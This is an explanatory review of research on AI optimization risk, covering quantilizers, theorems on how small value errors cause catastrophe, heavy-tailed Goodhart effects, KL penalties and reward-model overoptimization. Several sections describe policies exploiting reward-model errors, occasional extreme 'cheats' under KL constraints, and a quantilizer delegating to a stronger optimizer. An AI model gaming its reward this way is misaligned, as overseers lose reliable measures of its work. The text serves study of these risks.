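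A quantilizer is useful only if good plans are much more common than disasters. Suppose people produce a plan as good as the one we want with probability s, and cause disasters with probability d. To select good plans reliably, q has to be about s, so the chance of disaster can be as high as d/s. If one human plan in 100 is good enough and one in a million is disastrous, this bound is one in 10,000. If instead only one plan in a billion is good enough, the bound is 1,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

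The limit therefore works best on tasks that people can already do fairly well, which is also where it is least needed. Gillen compares a quantilizer with q = 0.001 to a person of one-in-a-thousand ability, though he warns against taking this too literally. But curing a disease that no researcher has been able to cure may require a plan that no person would think of.

For some scores, no value of q works well. A large q may let in too many mediocre actions, while a small q keeps mostly harmful ones. If the only way to score highly is to do something harmful, the designers need a better score.

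### Many limited choices

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where an agent makes one decision after another. Suppose an AI quantilizes separately at each of ten steps, with q = 0.01. Each step can become 100 times as likely as it is under ordinary behavior, so the whole sequence can become 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times as likely. If the top 1% at each step consists only of the next step in a disastrous plan, ordinary behavior would produce the plan once in 10²⁰ attempts, but the quantilizer would carry it out every time.

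The AI could apply the limit to the whole plan instead. The sequence would then be at most 100 times as likely, but the AI would be much weaker. If it spread its selection evenly over the ten steps, it would choose from the top 63% of actions at each one.

Risk also accumulates across separate decisions, though more slowly. If each decision has a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, an AI that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. Under the base distribution, where each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, that falls to about 1%. Designers would therefore need to limit the total risk across all of an AI's decisions, and perhaps across all its copies.

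A quantilizer could also hand its task to a stronger optimizer. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid doing this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. This was more reassuring in 2015 than it is now, when people routinely delegate work to AI agents. Designers would have to exclude some of that ordinary delegation from the base distribution.

### Who would accept the handicap?

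Marklund and colleagues note that engineers already often limit optimization by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, or by stopping training early. Companies have good reason to do this when too much training makes a product visibly worse, but less reason when the extra optimization seems to help and the danger is a rare disaster that nobody has seen yet.

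*Take Goodhart Seriously* calls for a principled limit on optimizing general-purpose AI because nobody can tell in advance how much optimization is too much. For the same reason, it is hard to agree on where to set the limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* adds that true quality may start to fall while the proxy score is still rising, so deciding when to stop requires separate evidence of quality.

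Christiano and colleagues worry that if powerful search proves very effective, someone will use it despite significant risks, which is partly why they want concepts that can support such a search safely. Gillen wants a softly optimizing AI mainly as an assistant for alignment research, to help find a more permanent solution. The limit on optimization would then be needed only until that work was done, but other developers would still have to hold back in the meantime, and the AI would have to be capable enough to speed up the work.

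## How small an error is enough for disaster

Several theorems bear on whether a nearly correct concept is safe to optimize as hard as possible. If it were, designers wouldn't need to limit the search. The answer depends mostly on what "nearly correct" means, because being slightly wrong everywhere has very different consequences from being badly wrong in a few places.

### A crash at a railway junction

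In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues imagine researchers who train an AI until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, then let it optimize the world. Let f(x) be the value people give to a state of the world x, and g(x) the value the AI gives it. In the simplest version, there are finitely many states, all values lie between 0 and 1, and the AI passes if g differs from f on at most a fraction β of the states.

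In their example, an AI controls two switches at a junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn. Unnecessary turns waste time, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

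This AI misjudges one state in four, so it passes if β is 1/4 or more, but it now ranks that state highest. Suppose the four states start out equally likely and the AI optimizes gradually, reweighting them as in Goldilocks' law with optimization pressure k. The chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50. Over the same range, average value to people falls from 0.5 to less than 0.01.

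The same trick works for any finite set of states, provided people don't value them all equally and regard none as perfect. Copying f and changing the value of the worst state to 1 produces what Cross and colleagues call a catastrophic value function. As optimization grows without limit, average human value approaches the worst possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and the AI's method of optimization. To exclude such functions, the test has to exclude every error. A junction with 20 switches has 2²⁰ settings, or 1,048,576, so a test that allows an error rate of one in a million would still pass an AI that misjudges only the worst setting.

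The accuracy requirement is looser if people regard some states as perfect. The AI can't rate any state above 1, so a crash that it rates at 1 only ties with the perfect states. To rate the crash above all other states, the AI must also underrate every perfect state. If 1% of states are perfect, an error rate of up to 1% can't produce a catastrophic function.

This is less reassuring than it sounds because the definition of "catastrophic" is so strict. Suppose people and the AI both gave 1.0 to letting both trains go straight, and the AI also gave 1.0 to the crash. The gradual optimizer would choose the crash half the time, but that doesn't count as catastrophic because another optimizer might break the tie the right way. But if there were a thousand perfect states and ties were broken evenly, the chance of a crash would be only about 0.1%.

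### A spike at the worst state

A sensible test would ignore tiny differences between f and g. Cross and colleagues therefore consider a second world, described by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Values vary continuously from state to state and cover the full range from 0 to 1. The testers draw states at random, and the AI passes if the chance that g differs from f by more than α is less than β.

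However small α and β are, as long as they are above zero, some catastrophic function passes. The proof builds one from f:

1. Trim the top and bottom of f by at most α/2, so that no state has a value of exactly 0 or 1.
2. Take a state that people give a value of 0 and raise its value to 1, with the values around it sloping back to normal over a short distance.
3. Do the reverse at some other state, so that the lowest value is still 0.
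4. Shrink both regions until a random test state falls inside them with probability less than β.

The raised state is now the only one with a value of 1, so unlimited optimization leads there. Knowing the worst state and always checking it wouldn't help the testers much, because the raised state could be a neighboring one where human value is almost as low.

Cross and colleagues concede that this function isn't particularly natural. In one dimension, with β at one in a million and all states equally likely to come up in the test, the two spikes together must cover less than a millionth of the line. It is hard to see why a network would learn something so narrow. But with more dimensions, the spikes can be wider. In ten dimensions, two round bumps with a radius of 0.2 take up about half a millionth of the volume, although each is 40% as wide as the world in every direction. A concept could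 therefore be wrong about a fairly broad region and still pass the test. This makes such errors look less contrived, but it doesn't show that training would produce them.

The theorem also applies only as optimization grows without limit, and a weak search is much safer. If β is one in a million and the search draws its candidates from the same distribution as the testers, best-of-1,000 selection picks a candidate from a misjudged region at most 0.1% of the time.

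A bound on the error in every state would be enough even for an unlimited search. Suppose g is never off by more than α anywhere. Let x be the AI's favorite state and y the one that people like best. Then

f(x) ≥ g(x) − α ≥ g(y) − α ≥ f(y) − 2α.

The middle step holds because the AI likes x at least as much as y. So if the AI's values are off by at most 0.01 everywhere, people lose at most 0.02, however hard it searches. But an AI that is exactly right about all but one state in a trillion can bring about the worst possible outcome. Wentworth is therefore right that errors do little harm if they are small everywhere, but no amount of random testing can establish that they are.

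### Leaving something out

People who write down a goal by hand often make a different mistake. They forget to include something they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models an AI that optimizes such a goal. In the model, a state of the world has several attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources force tradeoffs, and each attribute has a minimum value. The AI's goal depends on only some of the attributes.

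One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the system's objective because they are hard to measure.

Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 5 and 5, for a total of 16. At first the system uses spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to 5 each, which brings the total to 20, the highest possible. After that it can raise them further only by taking resources from the other two attributes. If their floors are zero, the system ends up with about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of about 14.1.

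Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the AI's goal is at its minimum. If one were higher, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something its goal includes. This is a precise version of Russell's observation about unconstrained features.

Whether the final state is terrible depends on how low the floors are. A second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every level of value u, the set of states that resources allow and that are worth at least u to people, ignoring the floors, is compact. Here, compact means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. If the condition holds, then for any level of value, however low, some floor for an omitted attribute guarantees an outcome at or below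 that level.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the actual floors may be high enough to prevent any loss. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An AI that cares only about happiness produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, people have lost, because the total was 6. If it started with 2 of each, they have gained slightly, even though the condition holds in both cases.

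The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If u is below that limit, every state that resources allow is worth at least u, and without the floors the set of these states is unbounded. But such a limit doesn't protect anyone, because one could squeeze the totals in the example onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which states people prefer, and the AI would still sacrifice all the beauty.

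Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. If this holds, optimization that settles on a final state must leave people worse off than when it started. In the example, the condition holds if the world starts with 3 units of each good but not if it starts with 2. Applying it only requires ranking states, not putting numbers on their value. The condition seems plausible for something like freedom or health, but it would be hard to establish for lesser goods, since one would have to know that no amount of anything else could make up for losing them. It also leaves open how soon the loss would come.

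These results are more worrying for handwritten goals than for learned concepts. Grace argued, using the example of noses, that a network with plenty of examples would be unlikely to leave out anything so important. But Neth notes that a goal can also be too simple without leaving anything out. Someone who doesn't know how much weight each attribute deserves might just add them up.

### The right attributes with the wrong weights

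Cross and colleagues consider this case. Their AI's objective includes every attribute that people care about, and more of any attribute always counts as better, but the AI trades them off differently than people do. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate figures for both. It can serve more meals by buying cheaper ingredients.

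An AI like this ends up on the frontier, where it can't get more of one attribute without giving up some of another. Cross and colleagues proved that for any point on the frontier, some value function that increases with every attribute has its maximum only there. For example, an AI with one such value function would give up customer satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. The worst possible outcome is therefore the point on the frontier that people like least.

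How bad that is depends on the details. Suppose satisfaction s and meals m are limited by s² + m² ≤ 100, and the owner values satisfaction twice as much as meals, so total value is 2s + m.

| What the AI maximizes | Satisfaction | Meals | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s + m | 8.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 1.9s + m | 8.8 | 4.7 | 22.4 |
| s + 2m | 4.5 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| s + 10m | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
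| s + 100m | 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.2 |

If the weight on satisfaction is wrong by 5%, the owner loses about 0.02% of the value. This supports Grace's intuition that an AI that cared slightly more about satisfaction than about joy wouldn't be a disaster. Even if the weight is wildly wrong, the owner still gets nearly half of the best possible value, because the AI never wastes resources that could have produced something the owner wants. Such an AI could bring about the worst possible state only if that state were incomparable with every other, meaning neither better nor worse on all counts. Cross and colleagues think this is possible but not very natural.

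A larger problem is that the theorem assumes the AI measures each attribute correctly. In a real system, "customer satisfaction" would itself be a learned concept and could have its own spike. An AI with perfect weights might then find a way of treating customers that scores much higher on its concept of satisfaction than it should.

### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund and colleagues' theorem about catastrophe instead gives the minimum a goal must contain to be safe, which is (1/p) · D(V† ‖ ε) bits of information about what the designer wants. A toy case adapted from theirs shows where the formula comes from.

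Suppose 1% of all conceivable outcomes are safe, and the outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups. Only one group is possible in the actual world, and the designer has to fix the AI's goal without knowing which. The AI then learns which group is possible and brings about the outcome in it that its goal ranks highest. The goal is reasonably safe only if it ranks a safe outcome first in a large share of the groups.

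Each term in the formula has a counterpart here:

- ε is the chance that the AI's choice is safe if its goal contains no information about what the designer wants, in this case 0.01.
- V† is the chance of safety that the designer insists on, say 0.5.
- D(V† ‖ ε) is the information needed, per group, to raise the chance from ε to V†. It equals 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits.
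- p is the chance that any particular outcome turns out to be possible, which is one in a billion, so 1/p is the number of groups.

Multiplying gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 0.3 gigabytes. This total is much more sensitive to p than to ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller would raise it to only about 5.6 billion bits, but the same change in p would raise it to about 230 billion.

A network with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, nearly 7,000 times as much. With these inputs to the formula, storage wouldn't be the obstacle. But the comparison is only an illustration, because the inputs are invented. A network's size also limits only how much information about human wishes it could hold, and doesn't show how much it does hold.

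Getting the information into the network might be difficult. When a person picks the better of two answers, the choice supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion choices to supply the required 0.3 gigabytes. Human writing contains far more information than that. A few hundred books of plain text come to 0.3 gigabytes, though most of a book isn't about what its author wants. Text also describes the world, which gives some idea of which outcomes are possible. The theorem assumes that the goal contains no such information beyond what the designer's wishes reveal, so a goal learned from text might need fewer bits about human wishes than the formula requires.

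The most questionable assumption is still the lack of generalization between outcomes, since the right concept is supposed to generalize. In the version of the theorem that groups similar outcomes into kinds, p becomes the chance that a capable AI could bring about some outcome of a given kind. If one kind were as broad as "everyone is alive and well", and a capable AI could bring it about half the time, the minimum would fall from billions of bits to about five.

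Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalization helps this much. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be either all possible or all impossible, so bringing about any outcome of a given kind is hardly easier than bringing about a particular one. Their argument seems right for narrow kinds. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and test logs, and if one record is impossible, a nearly identical one probably is too. The argument seems wrong for broad kinds, which contain very different outcomes that an AI could reach in different ways. But the broader the kind, the harder it is to believe that the AI's concept is right about every outcome in it, and a single spike among those outcomes would be enough to spoil the result.

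### What counts as a catastrophe

These theorems use different definitions of a bad result. Cross and colleagues compare outcomes with the worst possible outcome or with a threshold that can be set anywhere. An early version of the March 2026 paper on the information bound compared outcomes with what a very capable AI would achieve by pursuing a goal unrelated to human wishes. Its authors now consider that definition problematic because applying it requires knowing what such an AI would do to the world.

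*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two reference points instead. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events that had nothing to do with their wishes. Formally, that course of events is a random sequence of states that is independent of people's preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program.

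They illustrate this with the computer game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city, and the baseline is that the city continues to grow. A very short program could fill the world with random blocks or only air, destroying everything the player had built. A malicious AI could do worse. If the player were terrified of spiders, it could put up buildings shaped like giant spiders.

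A result V is then η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

η ranges from 0, which covers any loss, to 1, where the AI has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the difference between the baseline and an arbitrary world.

By this standard, some of the earlier examples look fairly mild. The recommendation system reduced total value from 16 to 14.1. If the baseline is 16 and the orthogonal value is 0, people lost about 12% of what they had. If the restaurant was worth 8 to its owner before the AI took over, even the worst AI in the table increased its value.

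The railway AI, by contrast, does worse than the orthogonal value. Setting the switches at random gives an average value of 0.5, and the AI drives the value toward zero, as a malicious agent would. All the fully catastrophic functions in Cross and colleagues are like this, because their highest value falls exactly on the state that people like least. It would be a remarkable coincidence for training to produce such an error by accident, but an ordinary disaster doesn't require one. If most possible arrangements of the world are worthless to people, as most arrangements of blocks are in Minecraft, then a spike in almost any random place is enough for disaster.

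### Whether training would produce such errors

Cross and colleagues say they proved only that catastrophic functions can pass the tests, not that training is likely to find one. They still take their results as a reason to limit optimization, for instance with quantilizers.

A small example shows why this distinction matters. Suppose the best good plan scores 0.999. Each plan has a one-in-a-million chance of being a worthless plan that the AI misjudges, in which case its score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the AI searches a million plans, the chance that a worthless one scores highest is about 0.1%. If it searches a billion, the chance is 63%, and for a trillion it is nearly 100%. But if misjudged plans never scored above 0.9, the chance would be zero however many plans the AI searched. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a test that measures only the rate can't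 tell them apart.

To estimate how likely a catastrophe is, we need a probability for each concept that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest starting from evidence that networks tend to learn simple functions. We could assume, for instance, that a function becomes half as likely with each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. A program that computes the correct values with one spike needs an extra instruction to create the spike. If this instruction takes 20 bits, the spiked version is about a millionth as likely as the correct one. If it takes 100 bits, the ratio is about one in 10³⁰.

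The length of the instruction depends on the programming language, and for any function there is some language in which its program is very short. So the assumption is weak until someone works out which language describes what is simple for a real network. The instruction "give the worst state the highest value" might also take very few bits, because a program that already computes human values could find the worst state without further information. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't rule out even the most malicious-looking errors.

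A useful result about likelihood would have to give the probability, for a particular kind of network and training data, that a search of a given strength ends in one of the network's errors. Nobody has proved such a result for a realistic system. But researchers can estimate the probability by choosing a task where they know the true values, training many networks on it, optimizing hard against each one, and counting how often the result is terrible.

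## How errors behave at the extremes

How often a hard search ends in one of a concept's errors depends on how the largest errors compare with the best true values. To study this, researchers write the score of a plan as

U = V + X,

where V is the plan's true value and X is the error. The simplest models assume that V and X are independent, so that good and bad plans are equally likely to be overrated. Ordinary testing measures the typical size of X, but what matters to a search for the highest U is how often X is very large.

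### Light and heavy tails

Suppose V and X are both normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. For a plan with a score of t to have a true value of v, its error must be t − v. The relative probability of this is

e^(−v²/2) · e^(−(t − v)²/2), which is proportional to e^(−(v − t/2)²).

The actual worth of a plan that scores t follows a bell curve centered on t/2. A plan that scores 10 is worth 5 on average and one that scores 100 is worth 50, so more optimization keeps helping.

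Suppose V is still normal but the error has a heavy tail, which falls more slowly than any exponential. One such error has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², with mean 0 and variance 1 like the normal error. A plan that scores 10 is then worth only about 0.4 on average, and a plan that scores 100 about 0.04. At high scores, the expected true value falls back toward 0, the average for a randomly chosen plan. This happens even though the average size of the error, ignoring its sign, is only 0.64, compared with 0.80 for the normal error.

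The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the difference by comparing the likelihood of different ways to reach a high score. If a true value or error of size x has a probability proportional to e^(−x²), reaching 100 with 50 of each gives an exponent of −5,000, and reaching it with error alone gives −10,000, so the top plans contain some of each. If the probability is proportional to e^(−√x), the even split gives an exponent of about −14 and a single extreme value gives −10. The top plans then owe their scores almost entirely to either true value or error, and nearly always to error when errors have the heavier tail.

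True value often has an upper limit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that in this case, if the error is independent, the expected true value may approach its maximum, level off below it, or return to the average as scores rise. Suppose half of all plans produce one carat of diamond and half produce none. The three errors in the table all have mean 0 and variance 1. The Laplace error's tail falls exactly exponentially.

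| Score | Chance of diamond, normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 80% | 51% |

The heavy-tailed error looks better than the normal one at low scores, but worse after a search through 4,000 plans. With the normal error, the best plan typically scores a little over 4 and produces diamond about 98% of the time. With the heavy-tailed error, the best plan scores about 10 and produces diamond about 60% of the time.

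### Weak, strong and benign forms

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how the correlation between score and true value changes when someone keeps only the top-scoring fraction of options. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak if further optimization becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful.

When true value and error are both normally distributed, the effect is very weak. The correlation among the top options goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and true value keeps rising. When true value is bounded and the error is exponential, true value levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, the effect is strong. True value first rises with more selection, then drops sharply back to its average.

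Among the top options, the correlation between score and true value can turn negative. When a power-law error pushes a plan over a high threshold, it tends to overshoot in proportion to the error the plan needed. A worthless plan needs a larger error than a good one, so if it passes the threshold, it tends to pass by more. The worst of the selected plans therefore tend to have the highest scores.

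El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for when selecting on a measure starts to do harm. If the measure's overall correlation with true value is ρ, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options may do harm. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.99 allows selecting only the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough, and harm can start much later when true value also has a power-law tail. In one of their examples, the rule gives a limit of about one option in 256, but the harm appears only near the top one in four million.

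They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal. The setting that scored highest on the measure achieved less than 2% of the best possible result on the true goal.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence and redefine the terms. They call the effect benign if the score stops being informative among the top options but true value still rises to its maximum, as it does when both quantities are normal. They call it weak if expected true value stays below its maximum, and strong if expected true value falls to its minimum. A heavy-tailed independent error that brings true value back to average is therefore strong in the 2024 sense but weak in the 2025 sense.

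For normal quantities that may be correlated, they show that the expected true value of options scoring above a high threshold t is about

t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of V, b is the variance of X and c is their covariance. With equal variances this is t/2, whatever the covariance. The result assumes that true value varies more than the error does. Otherwise a + c could be negative, and a higher score would mean a worse plan. But the score would then correlate negatively with true value from the start, which ordinary testing should reveal.

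### When worse plans have larger errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi's most surprising example is one in which an error with a lighter tail does more harm. True values are exponential, with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. Errors follow a power law, and large errors are much more likely for plans with low true value. In the version where the smallest error is 1, a plan worth v has an error above x with probability

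e^(−v(x^(b−1) − 1)),

where a larger b means a lighter tail. An error of 100 is so improbable for a decent plan that almost every plan with one is nearly worthless. Raising b makes such an error rarer, and a plan has to be even worse to have a realistic chance of it. With b = 3, plans that score above 100 are worth about 0.0001 on average. With b = 4, they are worth about 0.000001.

The surprising result comes from comparing the two errors at the same score. With b = 4, scores above 100 are also 100 times rarer, so reaching them takes a stronger search. If the search instead selects the top one in a million plans in both cases, the selected plans have an average true value of about 0.000001 in both. The coupling between error and true value causes this low average, and the lighter tail lowers it further only when the search aims for a fixed score.

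When the error is independent, selecting for a high score can't push true value below average, because a better plan needs less error to reach the same score. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* therefore objected to the word "catastrophic" for a result that is no worse than the starting point. According to the authors' reply, the word was chosen with "catastrophic forgetting" in mind, in which a network loses a skill completely. The reply added that for a superintelligent system, the starting point might itself be a disaster.

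Results can be much worse when the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail for worse options. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value of the selected option falls without limit.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Gui and colleagues show that if the error is normally distributed but its variance depends on an option's true value, a strong enough search selects options with the true value where that variance is largest. If the concept is least reliable about bad plans, the search can do worse than a random choice. In one simulation where this kind of error caused a decline in true value, the score still ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time.

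*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example where removing a concept's errors on excellent and terrible plans makes the outcome of strong optimization worse. True values and errors are independent and normal, with variances 1 and 4, so a plan with score t has an expected true value of t/5, which rises without limit as t increases. If all error is removed from plans worth more than 1 or less than −1, the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre plans with large errors, and expected true value levels off. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, the top of the range where errors remain.

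### Staying close to the starting policy

Kwa and colleagues also explain why KL penalties are unreliable under heavy tails. They prove that if the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence.

To construct such a policy, choose a very high score t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of t as they were. These outputs now add at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly

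(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

Suppose P(U > t) is 1/t³ and c is 10. If t is 1,000, the divergence is about 0.15 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats that the standard formula gives for choosing the better of two outputs. If t is a million, the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. But for normal scores, raising the average by ten standard deviations takes at least 50 nats.

When t is a million, the policy behaves as before 99,999 times out of 100,000. If true value has a light tail, the remaining outputs can't noticeably raise its average, but they will lower it if they are disastrous.

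The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both grow. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. In that case, a policy that already cheats occasionally can raise its score more by making its cheats more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, which may even get worse.

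A bounded score would prevent this, but it may leave out something important. A trading system rewarded on clipped profits, for example, could receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Another remedy is to replace KL divergence with a measure that responds more strongly to large changes in probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limits on Rényi divergence, a family of such measures, keep the expected score under control for a broad class of heavy tails. In the example with t at a million, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18 nats. The quantilizer's rule that no action may become more than 1/q times as likely is a limit on the Rényi divergence of infinite order. These limits also reduce capability, as the quantilizer does.

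### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Reward models are networks trained on preferences to score text. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The researchers compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions. They also applied the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of how far the top scores exceed a cutoff and should settle at a steady value if the tail follows a power law.

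Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's on Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous because of one outlier. The best result from an adversarial search for high-scoring text scored only 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

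This is some evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but the measurements cover the scores, not the errors. Still, a light-tailed score would be unusual if the errors had heavy tails. A sample of 16,000 texts also reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000. Researchers had already seen true quality fall as optimization continued, which independent light-tailed errors can't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value.

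Later measurements support this suspicion. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, had six reward models score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of math and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, best-of-n selection then helps at first and later fails. The top incorrect answer catches up with the top correct one at roughly

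n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1, this happens at about 7 answers when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and at about 3,000 answers when they differ by 0.25.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. For Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues had found no clear heavy tail in a Starling model of the same size. The spread of the top scores did not help predict where selection would do harm.

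Best-of-n selection depends only on how the answers rank, so squaring positive scores doesn't change which answer wins, even though it makes their tail heavier. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail of the scores separately for each prompt and select more cautiously when the tail looks heavy. Their method needs no correct answers to learn from, but it doesn't show whether the top scores belong to good answers or bad ones.

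### What to measure

These results narrow the dispute about exact identification. A concept that refers to the right thing but contains errors may still be safe to optimize hard, provided the errors have light tails and are not larger for bad plans. This requirement is much weaker than having no errors, but average accuracy doesn't show that a concept meets it.

A more useful test would generate many plans, establish the true value of each, and plot average true value against rank by score. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n selection can start to do harm only if this curve turns down somewhere. For n = 64, about half of the selected plans come from the top 1% of the ranking, so that part of the curve needs the most data. Testers can also plot the share of bad plans that score above each threshold, using a logarithmic scale for the share. This curve falls more and more steeply if the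 errors are normally distributed, and flattens out if they have a heavy tail.

Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which of Gui and colleagues' 65 combinations would benefit from less selection almost as well as their tail measure did. This is encouraging for simple tests, but the result applies to searches over 32 answers, and an error can have a heavy tail that shows up only in much larger searches. In their simulations, one such error still looked harmless after 512 samples, although in theory enough selection would bring true value back to average. A rare heavy-tailed component mixed into a mostly normal error could go undetected over far more samples, so testing on a sample cannot establish that a much larger search is safe.

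People can only guess how errors behave beyond the sample. In a discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one participant asked why errors should have heavier tails than true value. The reply was that Goodhart's law is common in the real world, and that most measures work only because people notice when they fail and fix them. A reward model that was as smart as the policy and kept learning might have smaller errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls the strong form a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal or, therefore, know the tail of the error. But testers don't need a formula for the goal if they can judge individual plans, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. The argument is stronger for plans whose true value people can't judge, because testers can't draw the curve for those plans.

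## What happens when reward models are optimized too hard

Researchers who study reward models often use a second, larger network's scores as the "true" values instead of human judgments. These scores are easy to obtain, so researchers can score every answer a search selects, however strange. This has made reward models the best-measured case of a learned concept of "good" under optimization pressure.

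### A large model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judge. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers recorded which answer in each pair had the higher gold score. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

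The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

The table shows the answers that best-of-n selection with a 12-million-parameter proxy chose for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

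| Answers searched (n) | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for a single question vary erratically like this, but averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

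### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found formulas for the average gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They set the starting policy's score to zero. For best-of-n selection the formula is

R(d) = d · (α − β · d),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

In both formulas, α measures how much early optimization helps and β measures how strongly the curve bends downward. The best-of-n formula was chosen using searches through at most 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for searches through up to 60,000.

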